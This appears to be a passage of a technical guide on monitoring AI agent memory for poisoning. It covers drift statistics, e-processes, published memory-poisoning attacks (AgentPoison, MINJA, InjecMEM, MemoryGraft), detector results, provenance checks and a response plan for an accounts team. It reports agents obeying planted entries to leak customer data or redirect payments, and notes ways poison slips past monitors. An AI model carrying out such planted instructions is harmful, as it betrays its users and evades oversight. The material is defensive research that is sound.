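Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs neither a fixed reference nor a guess about the poison. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for each note in the farthest bin and a 0 for every other note. As values arrive, it repeats these steps:

1. Add the new value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
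3. Compare the averages of the two parts at each split.
4. If they differ by more than chance would explain, report a change and drop the oldest values until no such difference remains.

The allowed difference shrinks as both parts grow, and it includes a correction for the number of splits. The window keeps growing while nothing changes, which makes ADWIN more sensitive to small changes. ADWIN can detect a slow ramp that two short adjacent windows would miss, because some of its splits compare this month's data with much older data.

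ADWIN was designed for systems that should adapt to change, which makes it risky as a defence. After it detects poisoning, it discards the older, cleaner data and keeps the newer, poisoned data as its baseline. The team can still use ADWIN as an additional alarm alongside the frozen reference.

### Tests that stay valid however often the team checks

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but one will eventually happen. Even with γ = 1,000,000, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is about 40%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, makes the same point about repeated ordinary tests. An e-process instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the team looks or when it stops.

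Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain the idea as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are designed so that, if the claim is true, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. Under Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 1%, the monitor raises the alarm when the gambler has 100 units.

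A simple bet on the farthest bin multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.09 for each note in that bin and by 0.99 for every other note. On clean data, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.09 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example, and the logarithm of the wealth is the CUSUM total without the resets.

Without resets, poisoning that starts later takes longer to detect. If 1% of notes are planted from the first day, the wealth reaches 100 after about 10,500 notes. If a year of clean notes comes first, say 50,000, the gambler loses steadily and has only about half a billionth of a unit left when the poisoning starts. The wealth then takes about 59,000 more notes to reach 100.

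Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial unit among gamblers who start at different times. Each gambler holds their share in cash until they start, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to one, which preserves the limit on false alarms. However, later gamblers start with very little money, so the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that any method with this kind of guarantee must have an extra delay of this order. In the accounts example, starting a new gambler each week in the proportions they recommend would reduce the delay from 59,000 notes to about 27,000. The stronger guarantee still makes the delay more than twice the CUSUM's 11,600.

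### Betting without knowing the clean distribution

The bets above require knowing the clean share of the farthest bin. A conformal test martingale instead ranks each new score among all the scores seen so far and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. *WATCH* (2025), which extends these methods to deployed AI systems, describes the standard version as a test of whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

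The standard version has the weakness of a growing reference, because scores from after a change join the pool. A conditional version by Shaer and colleagues, on which Liu and colleagues build, ranks each score only against a fixed reference sample. Because that sample has its own error, the method charges a small tax on every bet, equal to the possible error in the ranks. One formula for this error is

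√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the chance that the true error is larger.

For slow poisoning, the tax can exceed the winnings. With 13,000 reference notes and δ = 5%, the tax is about 0.012 per unit bet. On a scale from 0 to 1, planted notes in the farthest tenth have an average rank of 0.95, against 0.5 for clean notes, so planting a fraction ε of the notes raises the overall average rank by 0.45ε, or 0.0045 at 1% poison. A constant bet on the average rank therefore loses money on average, however long the team waits, unless more than about 2.6% of the notes are planted. Breaking even at 1% poison would take about 91,000 reference notes. A bet aimed at the far tail would do better, for the same reason that rare bins help PSI.

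### Results on deployed models

Liu and colleagues tested much larger changes, which affected every observation. When scores with a standard deviation of 1 shifted by 1 after 4,000 clean ones, the earlier conditional method had a median delay of 216 observations, compared with 24 when the shift came at the start. The new method's delay hardly depended on when the shift occurred. On an image classifier that received 8,000 clean images and then corrupted ones, the new method needed 51 images to detect the change and the earlier one needed 245. Their theory covers sudden, lasting changes. They also tested gradual changes but did not prove a limit on the delay for them.

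Farran's monitor, which checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens, detected changes about as reliably as the best alternatives on a standard benchmark. It took much longer to detect local changes. Slow poisoning is local in this sense because it leaves most notes unchanged.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used an e-process to detect when a vendor changes a grader without notice. Li set aside 200 items with human ratings and had the current grader re-score one of them after every five items in the stream. The e-process tracked the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings. New customers or planted notes can't affect this gap, because the items and their ratings never change.

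Li compared three methods on two datasets, using streams of 1,200 items in which the grader changed after 300. The usual practice of repeating a 5% test after every observation gave false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams with no change. The e-process gave false alarms on about 3%, and it detected a real update of the grader in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, gave false alarms on 8% and 3% after calibration on 60 clean streams, but it detected the update in only 8% and 40%. Even the e-process needed a median of about 500 items to detect a change that moved most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

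Li's monitor for the quality of the replies themselves also had trouble when quality fell slightly on only one topic. An e-process that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when the strong grader scored 30% of the items. Separate e-processes for each topic did detect it, although each needed a stricter threshold. This is another reason for the accounts team to follow bank-detail notes separately instead of adding up evidence from the whole week's notes.

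## What experiments on poisoned agent memory show

The accounts team's weekly PSI test needs about 55 planted notes among the week's 1,000 to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. Researchers who attack agent memories in experiments usually plant far fewer. Many of the detectors built in response to these attacks check entries one at a time instead of comparing distributions.

### How many entries an attack needs

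*MEMSAD* ran three published attacks against the same store of 1,000 clean entries. AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can write to the store, and it works best when a user's request contains a trigger phrase. MINJA assumes an attacker who can only send the agent queries, which the agent saves automatically. InjecMEM assumes a single interaction with the agent. *MEMSAD* planted 5 entries for AgentPoison, 10 for MINJA and 15 for InjecMEM, so poison never made up more than 1.5% of the store.

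The agent retrieved five entries for each request. These included at least one planted entry for 100% of AgentPoison's target requests, 14% of MINJA's and 7% of InjecMEM's. Without the trigger, AgentPoison's rate was 25%, and *MEMSAD* argues that earlier reproductions underestimated the attack by leaving the trigger out.

Even at a rate of 14%, the agent has a 90% chance of reading a planted entry at least once in 16 requests, if requests are independent. Reading an entry does not always lead to harm. After retrieving AgentPoison's entries, GPT-4o-mini carried out the planted instruction 20% of the time when it could only reply in text and 48% of the time when it could use tools.

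Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report that about 10 of the 110 records in Srivastava and He's MemoryGraft attack were poisoned. In their own experiment, they planted one document in a store shared by three agents that write company reports. Thornton planted two documents in a collection of almost 68,000 security questions and answers.

| Experiment | Planted entries | Clean entries | Share of poison | Result |
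|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, in *MEMSAD* | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | Retrieved for 100% of target requests |
| MINJA, in *MEMSAD* | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | Retrieved for 14% of target requests |
| InjecMEM, in *MEMSAD* | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% | Retrieved for 7% of target requests |
| MemoryGraft | about 10 | about 100 | 9.1% | About 48% harmful retrieval |
| Ahad and colleagues | 1 | 90 | 1.1% | Forbidden customer or patient data in 51 to 69 percentage points more outputs, depending on the model |
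| Thornton | 2 | 67,941 | 0.003% | Both documents retrieved together in 38% of 50 attacks |

The original papers also report strong effects. According to *MEMSAD*, the AgentPoison paper reported a retrieval rate of at least 80%, and the MINJA paper found that the agent saved the planted record in 98.2% of attempts. PoisonedRAG, an older attack on document collections, steered more than 90% of a model's answers with as few as five documents, and *MEMSAD* cites a similar success rate for it in collections of a million documents.

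A larger store offers some protection against attacks that don't use a trigger. In *MEMSAD*, MINJA's retrieval rate fell from 70% with 50 clean entries to 60% with 500 and 14% with 1,000. A difference in set-up may explain part of the steep last drop, because the 14% figure comes from the main experiment. MINJA's rate was 58% on a second store of 1,000 entries, which was drawn from encyclopedia passages and covered a narrower range of subjects. An accounts department's notes also cover a narrow range of subjects, so its 14,000 entries may protect it less than the same number of more varied entries would.

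Attacks of this kind also happen outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation, published in February 2026, that found 31 companies in 14 industries planting content in the memories of AI assistants.

### Whether a drift test would notice

The figures below are calculated, not experimental results. Suppose the accounts team's week contains 1,000 clean notes plus planted notes in the same numbers that *MEMSAD* planted, and the team tests the week's notes against its 13,000 reference notes at a 1% false-alarm rate. The PSI column assumes, as before, that all the planted notes fall in the farthest of ten equal bins. The last column assumes they all fall in a category that holds 1% of clean notes, and that the team raises an alarm when it counts 19 or more notes in that category.

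| Planted notes | Chance of an alarm from ten-bin PSI | Chance of an alarm from the count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 67% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 99% |

PSI and JS tests would raise an alarm barely more often than in a clean week, and a KS test would do no better. With 15 planted notes, the true gap between the cumulative curves is 0.013, below the KS test's threshold of 0.053. The count does far better, but only if the team chose the right category in advance.

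A high share of poison is also hard to detect in a small store. In MemoryGraft, poisoned records made up 9% of the store, but an estimate from 110 records is so noisy that the same PSI test would raise an alarm only about 16% of the time.

Monitoring retrieved entries would help detect some of these attacks. MINJA's entries made up 1% of the store but at least 2.8% of what the agent retrieved on target requests, because one of the five retrieved entries was poisoned in 14% of cases. AgentPoison's entries made up at least 20% of retrievals, but only while someone was using the trigger. InjecMEM's made up at least 1.4%, about the same as their share of the store, so monitoring retrievals might not help detect that attack.

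### Scoring single entries

The detector that *MEMSAD* proposes checks each entry before the agent saves it. It embeds the entry c and compares it with a list of recent requests, q₁ to q_m. The score is

s(c) = ½ × (highest cosine similarity to any request) + ½ × (average cosine similarity to all of them).

The first part of the score is high for an entry aimed at one request, and the second is high for an entry aimed at many. To calibrate the detector, the team scores a set of clean entries (50 in the main experiment) and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. The detector then rejects any new entry that scores above μ + 2σ. For example, if clean entries have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.46. A planted entry with a highest similarity of 0.78 and an average similarity of 0.30 scores 0.54, so the detector rejects it.

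The first half of this score measures the same similarity that determines what the agent retrieves, so an attacker who moves a note's embedding away from the target request makes the note look less suspicious but also lowers its retrieval ranking. *MEMSAD* proves that the two effects match exactly when the score uses only the highest similarity. For the combined score, it proves under an extra assumption that lowering the score also lowers the similarity to the target. The argument requires the recent history to contain the target request or something close to it. It also covers only continuous changes to an embedding, and *MEMSAD* acknowledges that text reworded without a change of meaning can escape the detector and still reach the agent.

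With ordinary requests in the history, the detector caught 40% of MINJA's ten entries (about four) and 20% of InjecMEM's fifteen (about three). It rejected no clean entries, and the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 0.4%. These detection rates are low for a filter, because the poisoned entries it misses enter the store. The detector is much more useful than PSI as an alarm, because even one rejection gives the team a specific entry to read.

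The detector missed all five of AgentPoison's entries until the history included requests with the trigger, and then it caught all five. An operator's history will normally contain the trigger only after someone has used it.

*MEMSAD* also reports that a combination of three detectors caught every planted entry without a false alarm, which is hard to reconcile with their separate results. The combination rejects an entry if any of the three does, yet one of them had a 1% false-alarm rate by itself. The paper credits the similarity score for the perfect result against MINJA, but that score caught only 40% of the entries when tested separately. The third detector, which relies on a hidden mark that the system puts in legitimate text, caught them all in simulation. According to the paper, however, it fails when an agent saves entries automatically, as agents do under MINJA. The work is a single-author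 preprint, and its main store consisted of synthetic entries, so the detection rates need confirming on real notes.

Its comparison with distance-based detectors is relevant to drift monitoring. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an entry lies from the centre of the clean entries, adjusted for their spread in each direction. Its AUC was 0.42 for AgentPoison, 0.69 for MINJA and 0.45 for InjecMEM, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The planted entries in AgentPoison and InjecMEM therefore tended to lie slightly closer to the centre than clean ones. At its usual threshold, the detector flagged every planted entry, but also 96% of the clean ones. The calculation above placed all the planted notes in the farthest bin, so it probably overstated how well PSI would detect them.

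How well distance detects poison also depends on the collection. Thornton measured each document's distance from the centroid in the security collection and in a collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are poison) and recall (the share of poison that is flagged). The best F1 was 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the security collection. If the detector caught all the poison at those settings, about one in 10 flagged documents was poison on Wikipedia and about one in 140 on the security collection.

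The planted documents covered subjects such as bypassing a login, which stand out among encyclopedia articles but not among security questions. A detector based on rare words showed an even larger gap, with an F1 of 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the security collection. A false note about bank details similarly blends in with an accounts department's records. The team therefore can't assume that a distance measure validated on general text will work on its own store.

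### Retrieval records, tool calls and writers

A planted entry that looks ordinary may still be retrieved in an unusual pattern. Thornton's retrieval score, the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive requests, reached an F1 of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security collection, the best result on each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would produce fewer than ten alerts a day on either collection and catch two thirds of the poison on Wikipedia, but only a sixth on the security collection.

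That score flags entries that the agent retrieves for a narrow set of requests. Ahad and colleagues instead look for entries retrieved for unusually many requests, and report an AUC of 1.000. Both methods can work because the attacks differ. Thornton's documents targeted one kind of question, while Ahad and colleagues planted a false company policy that all three agents consulted. A team that monitors retrievals should therefore investigate entries at both extremes.

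Tool calls also seem promising. Leong (2026) studied attacks that plant an address in an agent's memory and make the agent send data to it, in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. If the agent can learn the address only by calling a memory tool, the log of a successful attack must show a memory lookup before the message. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks under these conditions. A classifier trained on the call sequences reached an AUC of 0.99.

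That AUC measured only how well the classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones in sessions that were already poisoned. The pattern is useless by itself for separating attacks from normal work, because an agent doing normal work also looks up a customer's address before writing to the customer. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the pattern. If 1% of sessions are attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms are real. Models that never carried out the attack could still show the pattern in every session.

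Adding a check on the recipient did not make the detector reliable. A rule that flags email to unfamiliar outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business messages in the test, and flagging only messages that triggered both the rule and the detector still caught 45% of them. Leong recommended the detector as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation. In the later version, Leong also notes that the training data contained only 22 distinct feature patterns, so a simple lookup table did as well as the classifier.

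A drift test on the same pattern would also have trouble detecting the attack. If 24.7% of clean sessions show the pattern, the share rises to about 25.5% when 1% of sessions are attacks. In a week of 1,000 sessions, chance alone moves the share by about 1.4 points either way.

In many agents, the software retrieves memory entries automatically, so a log of tool calls doesn't show the lookup. With one model, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool and in none of the 141 where the software supplied the entries. Operators can make these lookups visible by logging automatic retrievals as separate events, which common monitoring standards already allow. Monitoring retrieved entries also requires these records.

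Information about who wrote the entries may be more useful than either content or tool calls. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks whether the entries in a batch share writers, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. Across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset, adding this check and a calibrated language-model judge raised the median share of attacks caught from 30% to 100%. The false-alarm rate stayed within a limit of about 8%. The check targets coordinated attacks, and slow poisoning produces no burst, so detecting it would depend more on evidence of shared writers.

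### How long poison lasts and how it spreads

Yang and colleagues ran agents through sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. They poisoned each sequence once, by appending text to something the agent read in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The next table shows their results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, on 93 sequences that each stayed within one type of work.

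| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed it | Poisoned sessions that involved later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 38% |

The differences come partly from how each system processes what it saves. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step dropped the planted text in about 39% of runs. Graphiti almost always stored the planted text, but its searches return short facts about relations between things, which can omit it. In *MEMSAD*, AgentPoison's retrieval rate similarly fell to zero when Mem0 rewrote the planted entries. The accounts team should therefore test its monitor on entries as its memory system stores them,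 since they may look quite different from the original email.

The last column gives the share of sessions in which the agent retrieved a copy that a later session had created, alone or with the original. When Yang and colleagues adapted the poison's wording to each memory system, these shares rose to between 37% and 63%, and the agent followed the poisoned instructions on between 9% and 46% of later tasks.

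In longer sequences that mixed all four types of work, the effect weakened over time for four of the systems but not for Letta, which keeps some information permanently in the agent's view. Its agent still obeyed the poison on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, Letta retrieved the poison in only 8% of later sessions, and its agent never obeyed it. With Memora, the agent obeyed on only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs. If 5.3% of the accounts agent's replies were harmful, its weekly PSI test would not reliably detect them, even if they all fell in one unusual bin, because the limit for reliable detection is 5.5%.

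Ahad and colleagues tested 14 planted documents on four models for up to 20 sessions, feeding the agents' reports back into the store after each session. Their measure of safe behaviour fell to 19.3% of its starting value within five sessions and stayed there. They chose these documents for their strong effect in the first test, so a typical planted document might have a weaker effect.

As agents copy poisoned entries, a drift test becomes more likely to detect them, but perhaps too late. *MEMSAD* simulated 20 agents sharing a store of 200 clean entries, and assumed a 30% chance that an agent would save poison again after reading it. Five planted entries became 28 over 30 steps, or 12% of the store. If the ten-bin PSI test compared this store with 13,000 clean notes, its chance of raising an alarm would be about 2% at the start and about 80% at the end. By step 14, however, 90% of the agents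 had read poison.

The similarity detector did not slow the spread at its usual threshold of two standard deviations, because most of the original entries got through. A threshold of one standard deviation stopped the spread completely, but in a separate test on a store of the same size, it also rejected 10% of clean entries. At that rate, the accounts team would have to read about 100 genuine notes a week.

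### Finding the entry behind a failure

Once poison affects an agent's behaviour, a monitor on its outputs may easily detect the change. The document that Ahad and colleagues planted made agents put forbidden customer or patient identifiers into their reports, and a simple count of those identifiers would rise sharply. Finding the cause is harder. An operator who sees the violations may blame the model and retrain it, but the planted document stays in the store, so the violations return. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap.

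One study applied a published tool for tracing failures in multi-agent systems to 64 failures known to be caused by poisoned memory. One of the tool's three methods wrongly attributed all 64 to the model. The abstract overstates this result by presenting it as the output of the whole tool. On ordinary failures, the tool finds the right cause about 53.5% of the time.

The abstract of the paper's first version overstates another result by claiming that four safety classifiers detected nothing across 510 checks. In the main text, the number is 508 and applies to AprielGuard, a classifier trained specifically on memory poisoning. Two general-purpose classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, flagged 20% and 30% of the agents' final combined outputs, respectively, but flagged little or nothing when they examined the planted documents. This supports checking what the agent produces as well as what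 it stores.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that inspecting the model can't settle whether the model or its memory is at fault. If a poisoned agent's session log leaves out what the agent retrieved, a badly behaved model with a clean memory could have produced the same log. But in 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An investigator who had kept that reasoning and the retrieved entries would know which entries to examine.

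The most direct test is to remove a suspected entry and run the task again. With this method, Ahad and colleagues identified the responsible document in 87.5% of cases and never blamed the wrong one. If an agent has retrieved ten entries, testing each takes ten extra runs, which is reasonable after an incident but too slow before every action.

*DriftGuard* tries to get the same information in advance. It first builds training data offline:

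1. Return the agent to a saved point just before an action.
2. Let it continue with the retrieved entries unchanged.
3. Let it continue again from the same point, after a language model has removed any suspected instruction from one entry and kept the harmless facts.
4. Record whether the action changed, whether an attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared and whether the agent now completed the task.

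It repeats each pair of runs and takes a majority vote on each of the four outcomes. A second model then learns to predict these outcomes from what is known before the action. In live use, this model scores each retrieved entry once, without extra runs, and flags it if the highest of the four predicted risks passes a threshold.

An airline example in the paper shows how an entry's content can mislead. An agent retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One is oddly worded and closely matches the request, but it's harmless. Another looks routine but supplies the attacker's payment address, so only neutralising that entry prevents the theft.

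*DriftGuard* calls this kind of harm "memory drift", but the term has little to do with drift between distributions. PSI, KS and JS don't measure what an entry makes the agent do. *DriftGuard* uses a causal test instead, which needs no reference sample and tests whether one entry changes one action. If the company signs up 500 customers abroad, the notes about them may produce a large PSI without any memory drift in *DriftGuard*'s sense. A single note with a false bank account may leave PSI unchanged and redirect every payment to that supplier. The causal test can also distinguish harmless change from poisoning, which a drift statistic can't do, but it works only on entries that the agent retrieves, so both methods miss a dormant note.

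Testing one entry at a time can also miss poison that has spread. If the agent retrieves both a planted instruction and a later copy of it, neutralising only one may change nothing, because the other still has the same effect. Yang and colleagues found originals and copies together in 13% to 32% of the sessions that retrieved poison, depending on the memory system. The accounts team could reduce this problem by grouping entries that come from the same source or have nearly the same content, and neutralising each group together.

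## Testing a monitor and acting on an alarm

The detection limits in the earlier sections come from formulas that mostly assume that notes are independent and that all the poison falls in one bin. The accounts team should run the whole system on its own notes before relying on a monitor, adding test entries whose number and timing it knows. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that known changes let a tester measure delays, misses and false alarms directly.

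### A trial with test notes

The team can proceed in this order:

1. Replay past weeks that the team has vetted, with the same features, reference and thresholds as in live use, and count the false alarms per month.
2. Add harmless test notes to copies of those weeks at several constant rates.
3. Add test notes on a rising schedule, starting from different weeks.
4. For each schedule, record how often the monitor raises an alarm, how long it takes and how many test notes enter the store first.
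5. Repeat the trial after every change to the embedding model, the software that runs it or the bins.

The team can test the monitor by adding test notes to a copy of the memory store, so the live agent never retrieves them. A note might record new bank details for an invented supplier. The notes should go through the memory system's usual processing before the monitor checks them. Each note carries a label that the monitor can't read, so the team can count the notes and remove them afterwards.

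The team also needs rules for counting alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set maximum delay after the change. Further alarms in that period are repeats, and alarms outside any such period are false. Without a maximum delay, almost any monitor would eventually pass. A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm within 69 weeks, even if it can't detect the test notes at all.

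Suppose that by June of the following year, the team has 60 vetted weeks of 1,000 notes each, none of them in the reference sample. It tests two monitors. One is the ten-bin PSI on distance from the centroid. The other counts the notes that record a change of bank details and raises an alarm at 19. All the test notes record such a change and fall in the farthest distance bin. The results below are invented but match the power calculated earlier.

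| Test notes added to each week | Weeks with an alarm from the count | 95% interval for the count's alarm rate | Weeks with an alarm from PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 60 | 0–5% | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | 8 of 60 | 7–24% | 1 of 60 |
| 10 | 40 of 60 | 54–77% | 1 of 60 |
| 15 | 59 of 60 | 91–100% | 2 of 60 |
| 50 | 60 of 60 | 95–100% | 39 of 60 |

The true false-alarm rate could be above zero even though the first row shows no false alarms. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives p ≈ 3/n, so 60 weeks without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a side effect. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 7.7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends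 a formula that lets the user choose the confidence level.

The team would need about 300 clean weeks, or nearly six years, to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1% this way. The replay can still catch large errors. If correlated notes had pushed the true rate to 10%, the chance of 60 weeks without an alarm would be 0.2%. Checking a rolling seven-day window every day would produce about 420 results from the same period but hardly any more information, because neighbouring windows share most of their notes.

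The table also gives a rough estimate of the delay before an alarm. At 5 test notes a week, the count raises an alarm in 8 of 60 weeks, so the average wait is about 7.5 weeks, during which about 38 notes enter the store. The interval is wide, so the true average could be anywhere from 4 to 14 weeks. At 10 notes a week, the average wait is 1.5 weeks, during which 15 notes enter the store.

For the rising schedule, the team adds 2 test notes in the first week, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and so on. The 60 weeks allow ten separate six-week runs of this schedule. Suppose the first alarm comes in week 2 once, in week 3 twice, in weeks 4 and 5 three times each and in week 6 once. The median delay is four weeks, by which time the store holds 20 test notes. In the slowest run, it holds 42 by the time of the alarm.

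Measuring only false alarms can make a useless monitor look excellent. In Singh's simulations, the MMD test raised almost no false alarms but also detected almost none of the gradual shifts Singh added to people's ages. The KS test raised about as few false alarms and detected the shift on up to 90% of the affected days. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged data. The Page–Hinkley test achieved this only at a threshold where it missed every change in one test stream, and two other detectors raised false alarms at every setting.

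### What to write down about a monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2025. According to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, participants complained of a lack of standards for monitoring, and one said that people ignore the need to measure and record uncertainty. A short record for each monitor would help, because an alarm rate means little to a reader who doesn't know what the monitor measures. For the bank-details count, it might look like this:

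| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured feature | Number of notes that record a change of bank details |
| Population | All notes the agent wrote or rewrote during the week |
| Reference | Vetted notes from January to March, of which 1% record such a change |
| Sample sizes | 13,000 reference notes and 1,000 new notes |
| Threshold and its basis | 19 notes, which independent clean notes would reach in about 0.7% of weeks |
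| False alarms in the trial | 0 in 60 weeks, so at most about 5% a week |
| Minimum detectable contamination | About 1.3% (13 notes a week) with 80% power, if all the planted notes record such a change |
| Delay | Median of four weeks and 20 notes when the number rises by 2 a week |

The record should also give the date of the last trial and the versions of the software that classifies and embeds the notes. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the inverse of the average time between false alarms. One false alarm every 100 weeks is a rate of 0.01 a week, or about 0.04 a month. Stating the time unit prevents confusion when the team compares a weekly monitor with a daily one.

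### What to check after an alarm

A participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly. The accounts team should therefore write its plan in advance. When an alarm sounds, the team should immediately copy the store and the logs, and require a person to approve any payment to a new account. It can then check the possible causes, starting with those quickest to rule out.

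**A changed model or embedding version.** The team should look for recent updates to the agent, the grader and the embedding software. It can also re-embed a few hundred reference notes and compare the results with the stored vectors, which a change in software settings alone can shift. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) compared a small embedding model running in 32-bit arithmetic with a faster 8-bit version. The median cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings of the same text was 0.956, an angle of about 17 degrees. In the 8-bit version, a text's embedding also depended on which other texts were in the same batch. Moving the 32-bit version to a different type of processor changed the angle by at most 0.04 degrees.

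A logging fault can change a distribution by duplicating notes, dropping days, leaving fields empty or cutting texts short. To look for one, the team can count the notes per day and check for repeated identifiers.

To check whether new users or topics caused the alarm, the team should split the week's notes by customer, sender and subject, then recompute the statistic without the new groups. If the alarm disappears, those groups account for it, but an attacker may still be behind them, so someone has to confirm that the new customers exist and that their notes make sense.

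The PSI term for each bin shows where to start when checking the source and content of the notes that moved. In the next example, the reference sample again has 13,000 notes and the week's sample has 1,000.

| Subject of the note | Reference share | Share this week | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice formats | 30% | 29% | 0.0003 |
| Customer preferences | 25% | 24% | 0.0004 |
| Supplier contacts | 20% | 20% | 0 |
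| Disputes | 15% | 14% | 0.0007 |
| Tax | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Changes of bank details | 1% | 4% | 0.0416 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0430 |

The PSI of 0.043 is well above 0.016, the 1% threshold for six bins. About 97% of the PSI comes from bank details, so the team can begin with those 40 notes instead of all 1,000. A normal week would have about 10 such notes.

Suppose 28 of the 40 notes came from emails sent by one outside domain. If the team removes those notes and recomputes the shares, the PSI falls to 0.001, so the notes account for nearly all of the change. The team should then call the suppliers concerned, using phone numbers it had before the emails arrived.

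The team should also check which bins grew, including common ones, since the planted notes won't usually be in the bins that shrank. A rise in notes about supplier contacts from 20% to 23% of the total would add only 0.004 to PSI, although it involves as many extra notes as the rise in bank details.

If the notes are poison, the team has to decide how much to remove. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, recorded each item's document, source, version and import batch, and the text it was cut from. In their simulated clean-up, each of three options eliminated the poison: removing everything from the affected source, everything from the affected batch, or only the identified items. Collateral removal of clean items was about 83%, 43% and 0% respectively.

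Removing single items is safe only if the records are complete, so Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. For an agent, the records must also link each note to the notes the agent read before writing it. Otherwise, copies the agent made in later sessions would survive. The team should also keep a list of removed items, because restoring an old backup could bring them back.

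### What a quiet week shows

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thorough the search was and how many people the study followed for how long. The same questions apply to a monitor that raises no alarm. A week without an alarm from the count makes 15 planted bank-detail notes unlikely, since the count missed them in only 1 of 60 trial weeks. It is weak evidence against 5 notes, which the count missed in 52 of 60 weeks. At that rate, someone could plant 5 notes a week for ten weeks, 50 in all, with about a 24% chance of never raising an alarm.

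The count doesn't measure planted notes on other subjects, so a week without an alarm doesn't rule them out. There may also be no alarm because the monitor has stopped working. The team can check this every month by running a copy of the current week's notes, with 50 test notes added, through the same software. If the count raises no alarm on this copy, something is broken.

### Signing entries

Because the monitors miss small amounts of poison, the team also needs measures that limit the harm from poisoned notes it hasn't detected. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a system in which a trusted server signs each note when the agent saves it. The server uses a secret key to compute the signature from the note's text, session and time. When the agent retrieves notes, the system ignores any that lack a valid signature.

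Sharma tested this on 15 questions about company policy, with planted notes that gave false answers. When an attacker inserted the notes directly into the database, the agent gave the false answer in 93% to 100% of cases without signatures and in none with them. Signing doesn't stop poison that arrives by email, because the agent saves the note itself and the server signs it. In the tests, notes with valid signatures still produced the false answer in 93% to 100% of cases. But the signatures identify the session that wrote the notes, which helps the team trace and remove them.

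Sharma adds a second defence against signed poison. The system finds the 20 notes closest to the request, draws five at random and generates a reply. It does this five times, and a second model labels each reply as correct, malicious or neither. The agent gives a reply with the most common label. If one of the 20 notes is planted, each draw has a 1 in 4 chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

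Σ C(5, i) (1/4)ⁱ (3/4)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 3, 4 and 5, which is 10.4%.

In 450 trials with one planted note, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. In a separate test, the agent itself wrote the poison after a conversation with the attacker, and the defence lowered the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

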